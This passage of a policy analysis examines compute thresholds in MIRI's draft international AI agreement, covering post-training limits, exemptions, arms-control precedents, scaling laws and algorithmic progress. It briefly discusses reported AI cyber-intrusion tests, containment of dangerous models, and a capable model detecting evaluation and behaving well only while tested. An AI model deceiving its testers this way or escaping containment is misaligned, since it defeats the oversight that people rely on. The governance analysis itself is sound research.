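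Without this lower limit, developers could keep improving the strongest existing models. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Subtracting the 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 leaves roughly 7 × 10^23 for the additional training, seven times the proposed limit. Both totals are rough, so the difference is even less certain, but a similar upgrade would probably be illegal under the draft.

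MIRI's limit is the same whatever the size of the original model, and equals 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The EU's one-third rule for modified models depends on the original compute, so for V3 it would apply from about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed limit is easier to apply because inspectors don't need to know how much compute went into a model that somebody else trained years ago.

According to the draft's commentary, the lower limit on post-training is meant for models older than the agreement. But Article II defines post-training as any training after pre-training, so read literally, the limit also applies to new models. A company could get approval to pre-train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP but not to post-train it with 2 × 10^23, even though the total would be well below 10^24. The table above applies the lower limit only to older models, and a treaty should do the same.

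Much of the computation in a reinforcement learning run goes into generating attempts at a task, which the training program then scores. Article II also doesn't specify whether generating those attempts counts as training or as ordinary use of the model. If it counts as training, developers will reach 10^23 FLOP much sooner.

### Exemptions and changes to the numbers

The Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exemption could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council for an exemption, while the November draft requires no vote but lets the United States or China veto it.

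These exemptions depend on a model's purpose, which a developer can describe loosely. For example, a company might train a large general language model on medical text and call it medical technology. Article IV sets no upper limit on the compute of an exempt run, so whether a large run is exempted depends on the Director-General's judgment and the two vetoes. It also leaves open whether a presumption of approval replaces the inspectors' written consent or only the Technical Body's part in the process.

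The Director-General could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Technical Body could also propose changes in the ordinary way, subject to veto. The council could amend the agreement itself by consensus, and it would hold a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have states review the thresholds every year but has no comparable emergency power.

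Scher and colleagues regard the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, but it is just as effective at blocking attempts to strengthen the agreement. If the Director-General lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23 FLOP after an unexpected advance in training methods, either the United States or China could restore the old limit after thirty days by refusing to approve the change.

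In the earlier version, the council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they couldn't agree on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority could adopt it. *Article XIV* of that version also let any member state propose an amendment. Under the November draft, other states can only send recommendations to the Executive Council.

A majority could therefore have lowered the threshold over American or Chinese objections, though it is unclear whether either country would have obeyed. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement more flexible, which seems right for changes that both countries want. But the threshold is most likely to need lowering when somebody has found a way to do more with less compute, and the country that found it would have the most to lose from a lower limit.

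### Three invented cases

A university laboratory would use 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train a model with 2 billion parameters on about 420 billion tokens. This is half the Monitored Threshold, so the laboratory wouldn't have to report the run or get permission. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take nine days on sixteen H100s, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary*. If the laboratory used a larger cluster, the chips would have to be in a monitored facility, but the laboratory still wouldn't have to report the run or get permission for it.

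The laboratory could still cross the threshold without noticing. If it trained three full versions to compare settings, inspectors could treat them as one search and count a total of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft gives no conversion factor for 32-bit arithmetic, but if each operation counted as two 16-bit ones, a single 32-bit run would come to exactly 10^22 FLOP. If the laboratory were testing a new method that made training much more efficient, the separate restrictions on research could also apply, regardless of the model's size.

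The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a less scrupulous laboratory could stop just short of 10^22 FLOP, begin another run from the resulting model, and repeat this a hundred times. This would take years on sixteen H100s, and inspectors might decide that the whole series was one run. It would be simpler to count all the training a model has received since the agreement took effect.

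Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3, and falls within the monitored band. Canada submits the code, data and FLOP estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors travel to the data centre. They find that the company uses an optimiser it invented after the agreement took effect. The company has to replace it with one on the whitelist before the inspectors will sign off on the training run.

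Training would take about nine days on a thousand H100s, but approval could easily take longer because the inspectors have no deadline. If a checkpoint proved unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, the Technical Body could pause the run and similar runs at other companies. If nothing went wrong, the company could release the model without a further licence, because Article IV regulates training and not release. Any later fine-tuning above 10^22 FLOP would need a new approval.

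Finally, suppose a start-up wants to fine-tune an open-weight model from before the agreement. The model has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it on another 480 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the limit for post-training, so the run is illegal and the inspectors can't approve it, even though it uses less compute than the Canadian company's run. The start-up could seek an exemption, but Article IV mentions exemptions only from the 10^24 limit and the approval requirement. It is unclear whether the Technical Body could also lift the post-training limit.

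The different treatment makes sense for a model of this size, because the start-up would end up with a model trained with 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, more than six times what the draft allows for a new one. The start-up could still train on up to about 24 billion tokens without approval, and could apply for approval to train on about 240 billion, which would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP. A typical small fine-tuning job on 100 million tokens would use about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so most people who adapt open models would stay far below the level at which approval is required.

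The rule is harder to defend if the old model took little compute to train. Suppose the start-up chose one trained with only 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another 2 × 10^23 FLOP would bring the total to 2.5 × 10^23, less than the Canadian company's model took. The draft would still ban the run, because it treats any training of an older model as post-training. Applying the lower limit only to existing models trained with more than a set amount of compute would solve this, but inspectors would need a reliable estimate of each model's original compute.

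### Do the arms-control precedents fit?

Scher and colleagues support their draft with examples from arms control. They acknowledge that these precedents can show only that states can agree on such provisions, not that the provisions would work for AI.

MIRI's draft agreement cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. The treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Like Article IV, it restricted new work without undoing what already existed, since both countries kept their larger warheads. But MIRI's threshold achieves its purpose only if models below it are safe, while the negotiators did not choose 150 kilotons as a safe yield, and a warhead of that size can still destroy a city. A fixed compute cap also allows more capable models as training methods improve, whereas a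 kiloton is always the same amount of energy. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to verify the size of a test.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for setting a limit below what states have already built. It named dozens of large warships that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap. In this respect it was stricter than MIRI's draft, which wouldn't require anyone to delete a model. The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies responded by building many cruisers at or near that weight. AI developers would probably respond in the same way by training many models just below 10^24 FLOP, and a drafter should plan for that. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later.

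START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required each side to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. It best matches the inspections in MIRI's draft, because American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites in the first few years after it took effect in 1994. Rivals that accepted inspections at their missile bases might also accept them at data centres. But the START inspectors checked weapons and facilities, and had no power to stop the other side from starting a project.

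The closest example Scher and colleagues give of such a power is that of federal meat inspectors, who must be on site for American slaughterhouses to operate. Those inspectors work for a government that wants its meat industry to succeed, whereas a Chinese inspector deciding whether an American company may train a model would work for that company's main foreign competitor.

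## Placing the line below an unknown point of danger

Giving two governments a veto over each other's AI companies makes sense only if the ban begins in roughly the right place. MIRI explains its choice in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the same reasoning would support almost any low line:

1. Developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.
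2. If the model turns out to be dangerous enough, it may by then be impossible to contain.
3. A rule meant to prevent such a model must therefore apply before training, to something a developer can measure in advance, such as compute.
4. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.
5. A line that is too low forgoes useful models, but a line that is too high could allow a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
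6. The line should therefore be well below today's largest training runs, and a line at 10^26 FLOP acts too late.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. A driver who knows the cliff is there, but not how far away, should brake. The comparison assumes that AI development is heading for disaster, which many critics dispute. It also leaves out the option of slowing down to look, which is roughly what a licence with safety tests would do.

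Developers can learn something earlier than the argument implies by testing checkpoints during training. But these tests can understate what the finished product will do. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

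### What scaling laws can predict

If someone could calculate a model's abilities from its training compute, a drafter wouldn't have to guess where to set the threshold. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to small training runs to predict the loss of a larger one, come closest to this. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

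The DeepMind study behind the figure of 20 tokens per parameter fitted this formula, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

L ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.92. At 10^26 FLOP, the parameter and token counts are both ten times larger and the loss is 1.80. A hundred times more compute reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 6.8 equally likely choices to about 6.1.

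No one can tell from a loss of 1.80 whether the model can break into a computer network. MIRI points out that loss means nothing by itself. A forecaster would have to relate it to a benchmark and then show that the benchmark matches some real-world ability, which is notoriously difficult.

Even predicting benchmark performance from loss is unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Results also changed with the set-up. On one common-sense test, models in one study got better and then worse with scale, while models in another followed a clean curve. The data came from only two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques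 might remove some of these irregularities.

More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as they were trained on the same data. This helps a company compare its own models, but a regulator has to compare models from companies that use different data and keep changing it. Even with the same data, equal loss doesn't reveal in advance what the shared capabilities will be.

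Sudden jumps in capability make it especially hard to set a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill grows smoothly. They may well be right, but smooth growth in skill can still cause a sudden jump in harm if the harm itself is all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step it completes 61% of attacks, and at 99.9% it completes 95%.

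Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. Both are improving quickly, so a curve fitted to last year's methods doesn't describe next year's models. MIRI notes that if the halt under its own agreement stopped this progress, researchers might be able to make solid predictions. Negotiators could then set the threshold on better evidence than they had when they signed.

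### MIRI's gamble

MIRI admits that adopting its threshold would be a bet that nobody can train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. It would also be a bet that later illegal research would not make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would monitor runs below that level.

The size of these bets depends on what the line is for. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing AI from advancing beyond its present level. Someone who worries mainly about jobs might want the second, because even a slightly better model could put more people out of work. That person would set the line low enough to prevent anyone from training a model more capable than existing ones.

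MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that the danger begins above the best existing models, and would like people to have the most advanced AI that is safe. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far above the frontier the danger begins.

Both aims currently lead to similar thresholds, but the thresholds would diverge as evidence came in. If researchers showed convincingly that superintelligence needs at least 10^28 FLOP, MIRI would have reason to raise its threshold substantially, while someone who wanted to freeze capabilities would not. If better methods allowed a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to overtake today's best models without coming near superintelligence, the freeze would have failed, but MIRI's agreement would still be working. A legislature should therefore state its aim in the law so that the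 people who later revise the threshold can judge what it needs to achieve.

### Whether 10^26 has proved too late

When MIRI set out its reasoning, it believed that no existing model was dangerous in the relevant sense, but that frontier models might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

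The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides some of the best evidence since then. The institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had built a simulated company network with strong security controls and had not deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

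Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

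The results support the claim that people learn what a model can do only after training. The institute spent five months on the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer. The results also make the worry about containment more concrete, because a developer has to keep a model like this inside a computer network. But breaking into an undefended simulation is a different task from escaping a laboratory whose staff are watching for trouble, and the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without losing control of it.

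It is harder to say whether a line at 10^26 FLOP would have come too late for these models, because OpenAI has not published their training compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was trained in the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive said they were Blackwell chips, which are roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days and reach nearly 8 × 10^26 in three months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted, but the run probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

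If so, a ban at 10^26 would have prevented GPT-6 Astra, and a reporting duty would have alerted the government before anyone tested it. The cyber results alone therefore don't show that 10^26 is too high.

Anthropic has provided better evidence for that. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes a December statement in which the company put most of its recent frontier models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many of them at considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, but does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

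OpenAI's 2025 flagship model, GPT-5, probably also stayed below the line. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the final run of this newer and better model below that of GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A threshold of 10^26 thus misses many of the models that governments would most like to know about. This is a good reason to lower a reporting threshold to around 10^25, but it gives little support for 10^24, since "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean half as much or a twentieth. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish the training compute of their leading models. Companies already know these figures, so publishing them would take almost no effort and would settle much of this dispute.

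None of these models is a superintelligence, so a ban at 10^26 would not yet have failed at the task MIRI cares about most. But someone who thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already too dangerous can't solve the problem with any training threshold, however low, because the model exists. Scher acknowledges that banning large training runs while letting people go on using AI is fine only as long as nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, the limit has to apply to something other than training.

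### Why 10^24 and not 10^23 or 10^25

Not knowing where the danger begins is a reason to leave a margin of safety, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a larger or smaller number. The same objection applies to 10^24, because regulators who don't know where the danger begins can't know that a threshold of 10^24 is safe and one of 10^25 is not.

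MIRI answers that it chose the number based on other considerations. Existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B lie just above 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold stays close to familiar systems. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, so hobbyists won't reach it by accident, and the lower threshold of 10^22 is too high for ordinary computing to cross. MIRI also expects the agreement to take effect a year or two after it made its estimate, by which time the same compute will produce a more capable model.

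These considerations narrow the range but do not produce a single figure. A drafter could calculate one by starting from 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs that had caused no catastrophe by early 2025. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training. Dividing by that ten, and by another nine for two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, gives a threshold close to 10^24 FLOP.

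Someone who started from a different model, or thought that the largest models of early 2025 already included most of the gains from post-training, would end up at 10^25. Someone who instead added another factor of ten for unknown risks would end up at 10^23. The advantage of this method is that critics can see which factor they disagree with.

### A rough filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but would use them differently. They argue that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The errors add up, so if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

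Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an initial filter that selects models for reports and tests. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. A few precautions could apply automatically above the threshold, but developers should be able to drop them if a model proves safe. Heim and Koessler also think that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds. In 2024 they described 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP as a very cautious range for any threshold, with a large safety margin but also the greatest chance of burdening companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

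A ban at 10^24 conflicts with most of this advice. A developer can't prove that a model is safe if the law forbids training it, so the precaution can never be lifted for that model. MIRI would reply that a filter works only if people can safely test whatever passes through it. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but fears that a test after training could come too late.

This is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides. Testing after training has worked so far for models like GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can show that it will work for a much more capable model, which might detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. The case for a ban is strongest for the largest new runs, where surprises are most likely, and gets weaker further below the frontier. Heim and Koessler accept part of this argument and would consider keeping a threshold below the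 frontier if society failed to adapt quickly enough to more capable AI.

Hooker goes further in her criticism. She considers the relationship between compute and risk so uncertain, and so quick to change, that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. A ban at 10^24 would therefore have stopped Falcon but allowed Llama, even though Llama was the stronger model.

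Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. A filter can tolerate some mistakes of this kind, because a harmless model that crosses the line only has to undergo some tests. This defence does not apply to a ban, which would prohibit the model. Supporters of a low line could answer that small models are getting more capable, as Hooker emphasises, and that this is a reason to lower the threshold. A lower line would catch more of the models that a higher one misses, but it would also catch more models like Falcon.

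Newer training methods have weakened the link further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. Extra training in reasoning, together with more computing time per answer, raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, and the large model's compute usually doesn't count towards the small one's total.

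Compute used after training causes a similar problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it by giving it far more compute for each task. This has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Advocates can allow for all these methods by choosing a wider margin, but the threshold then depends on guesses about several techniques as well as about where danger begins.

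### The record of models at 10^24

Critics can also point out that developers have already trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP. Millions of people have used these models, researchers have tested them, and none has caused a catastrophe. The uncertainty is therefore about models trained with more compute than these.

The record is reassuring about those models, and MIRI's draft agreement relies on it in letting people keep using them, but it is less informative about very unlikely disasters. If each of a hundred models had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. A clean record across a hundred models therefore can't rule out a 2% risk per model, which would be intolerable if the catastrophe were human extinction. The rest of the reassurance has to come from tests and from understanding what the models can do.

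Advocates also reply that the record reflects only the methods used at the time. A model trained next year with 10^24 FLOP and better algorithms may be far more capable than DeepSeek-V3. This is a good answer for an ordinary law, which lets developers use any algorithm. It is less convincing for MIRI's draft, under which inspectors would reject any algorithm developed after the agreement. If they succeeded, a new run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP should produce a model similar to gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download. The ban on runs between 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then mainly protect against inspectors missing a new method. That protection may be worth having, but the drafters should defend the ban on those grounds.

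### An expected-cost example

The choice of a line depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and what people would lose by going without larger models. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Let P be the chance that a dangerous model can be trained with no more compute than the line allows, K the cost of the catastrophe and B the value of the models that a ban prevents. The expected cost of a line is then:

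P × K + B

All the numbers in the table are invented. Costs are in trillions of dollars. For comparison, the world's annual output is a little over $100 trillion.

| Ban from (FLOP) | P | B | Total if K = 100 | Total if K = 1,000 | Total if K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.1% | 20 | 20.1 | 21 | 30 |
| 10^24 | 0.3% | 12 | 12.3 | 15 | 42 |
| 10^25 | 1% | 7 | 8 | 17 | 107 |
| 10^26 | 3% | 3 | 6 | 33 | 303 |
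| 10^27 | 10% | 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The best line is 10^26 FLOP if the catastrophe would cost about a year of world output, 10^24 if it would cost ten times as much, and 10^23 if it would cost a hundred times as much. Dividing the odds by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost by ten, so someone who puts the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion but thinks every value of P is ten times too high should choose 10^26.

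In this example, lowering the ban from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP costs another $5 trillion and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about $700 trillion. The benefit depends on the chance that danger begins between the two lines. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. This is a strong argument for having a limit somewhere, but someone who puts the chance at 10% and is sure that all of the danger lies above 10^26 FLOP would expect no benefit from lowering the ban to 10^24.

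If extinction is infinitely bad, as many people would say, the lowest available line is best as long as each step down removes some risk, however small. Someone who holds this view has to decide where to stop based on what is practical. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed performs in about 28 hours. The same commenter considers a limit that low impractical to enforce, and wants a plan that doesn't depend on one.

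The example also supports Heim and Koessler's view that milder rules can have lower thresholds. Suppose a reporting duty sacrifices only 1% of the benefits that a ban would, and prevents a tenth of the catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the best threshold is 10^24 FLOP for the reporting duty and 10^26 FLOP for the ban.

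## Correcting the line for algorithmic progress

The odds in that example would change over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability as they improve their training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from data. It will narrow the margin that a fixed line leaves, even if that margin is wide today.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, the gain is 2×. A developer whose methods have become ten times as efficient can use 10^24 FLOP to train roughly the same model that once took 10^25.

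### How fast the requirement falls

The figure that policy papers usually cite comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few collections of Wikipedia and news text. They then fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every token is worth more each year:

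L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

As before, L is loss, N is parameters and D is tokens. t is time in years, and A, B, α and β are constants. The rates a and b are how quickly developers learned to get more out of parameters and data. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, apparently from the same study. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, brought a gain of 7.2×, or about two years of ordinary progress, but the interval runs from 3.3× to 45.7×.

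The threefold estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Developers adopted better methods and larger computers in the same years, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. Ho and colleagues calculate that nine years of progress multiplied efficiency by about 22,000, but their data never show a gain of even 10,000×. They also measured only pre-training, so the estimate leaves out the reasoning training behind much of the improvement since 2024.

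In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher tried to include post-training in an estimate of algorithmic progress. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by 16× a year at the median level and by almost 60× a year on a weighted average.

Individual levels gave estimates from 2× to 30,000×, and a critic in the comments said this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic blamed two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability, but withdrew the point after Scher removed both and still got 16× and 44×. The critic also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and that the comparison ignores the extra compute reasoning models use per answer, and these objections have held up better.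 Scher settles on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Two of Alibaba's models make the higher figures easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Qwen2.5-72B took well over 10^24 FLOP and Qwen3-30B-A3B took less than that, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped only the weaker model.

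Other estimates that try to capture more than pre-training vary almost as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a method much like Scher's to a different index and reports a median of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5× a year from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, but it uses only two model families to estimate how much extra compute lengthens those tasks. Anson Ho, who jointly led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

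Studies of pre-training alone give lower figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of successive years, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. They measured a gain of 1.57× a year on fairly easy benchmarks.

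| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Years for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, small runs | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 10.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pre-training to GPT-2's loss | 2.5× | Not given | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 4.7 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Length of tasks, with post-training | 3.5× | Not given here | 3.7 |
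| Epoch AI | Best guess, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |

A drafter shouldn't simply average these rates, because they measure different things. Scher measures how quickly developers can repeat an existing achievement with less compute, often with help from the model that achieved it first. This is the right rate for estimating when a small company could match GPT-6 Astra. It probably overstates how quickly the compute needed for superintelligence is falling, because developers have no superintelligence to learn from.

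### How long a fixed line lasts

A simple formula turns any of these rates into a date:

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute a capability needs by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs C(0) today will need C(t) = C(0)/r^t after t years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will therefore need 10^24 when r^t reaches 100, so t = log 100 / log r. This takes 4.2 years at 3× a year and 2 years at 10×.

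A fixed high threshold therefore goes out of date. President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. That much compute can now train a model that would have taken about 3 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of that time if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, or about 10^29 FLOP if it is 10× a year. A state that copies the number today adopts a much looser rule than the original.

By the same arithmetic, a low line can only delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by 3× a year, developers could reach it under a line at 10^26 after 2.1 years and under a line at 10^24 after 6.3 years. At 10× a year, they would need one year and three years. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^24 therefore adds 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2 at the faster one, however much compute the capability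 needs today. Any longer delay would require lowering the line further or stopping algorithmic progress.

All these dates assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues looked for acceleration and found no strong evidence of it, but their data end in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would begin to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, and they think this figure has been rising. If it reached 15%, r would grow and any fixed line would fail sooner than the formula predicts.

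### Lowering the line

The obvious correction is to lower the threshold as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers this necessary once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold.

A law could fix the schedule in advance. If the threshold for a ban started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after five. Before the end of the sixth year, the ban would forbid a training run the size of GPT-2's.

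Such a schedule needs no further votes, and companies can plan around it, but it fixes a rate in law when nobody knows the true one. If legislators assume 3× and the true rate is 10×, then after three years the effective limit will be 37 times higher than they intended. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be 37 times too strict. A drafter could instead tell the regulator to measure progress, for example by training a small reference model with the best known methods every six months, and to adjust the threshold to match. This would track the real rate better, but the regulator would need the power to act quickly after another jump like the transformer.

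The line also can't keep falling indefinitely. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^20, about what one H100 can do in a day, in 8.4 years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year and in 4 years if it fell by a factor of 10. Regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model. The limit might make that happen sooner, since companies that can't legally use more compute have a strong incentive to work on efficiency.

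Some supporters of a low threshold doubt that regulators would ever lower one, so they argue that legislators should start far below the level that current methods justify, even if the number looks absurd. Europe's short record fits their prediction. The European Commission raised its lower threshold tenfold before adopting it, and most of the pressure to change the higher threshold is to raise it too.

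But no one can build in enough margin for a fixed line to last very long. If efficiency triples each year, the line would have to start at 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP to be equivalent in ten years to 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency grows 10× a year, it would have to start at 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed performs in ten seconds. Someone who expects progress that fast, and doesn't expect the threshold to be lowered over time, should treat any compute threshold as temporary.

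One proposal discussed online would instead raise the thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule, with a lower threshold for mandatory oversight and a higher one for a default ban. The aim is to avoid the sudden leap in capabilities that might follow the end of a pause. An international board of experts could vote to lower the thresholds quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient.

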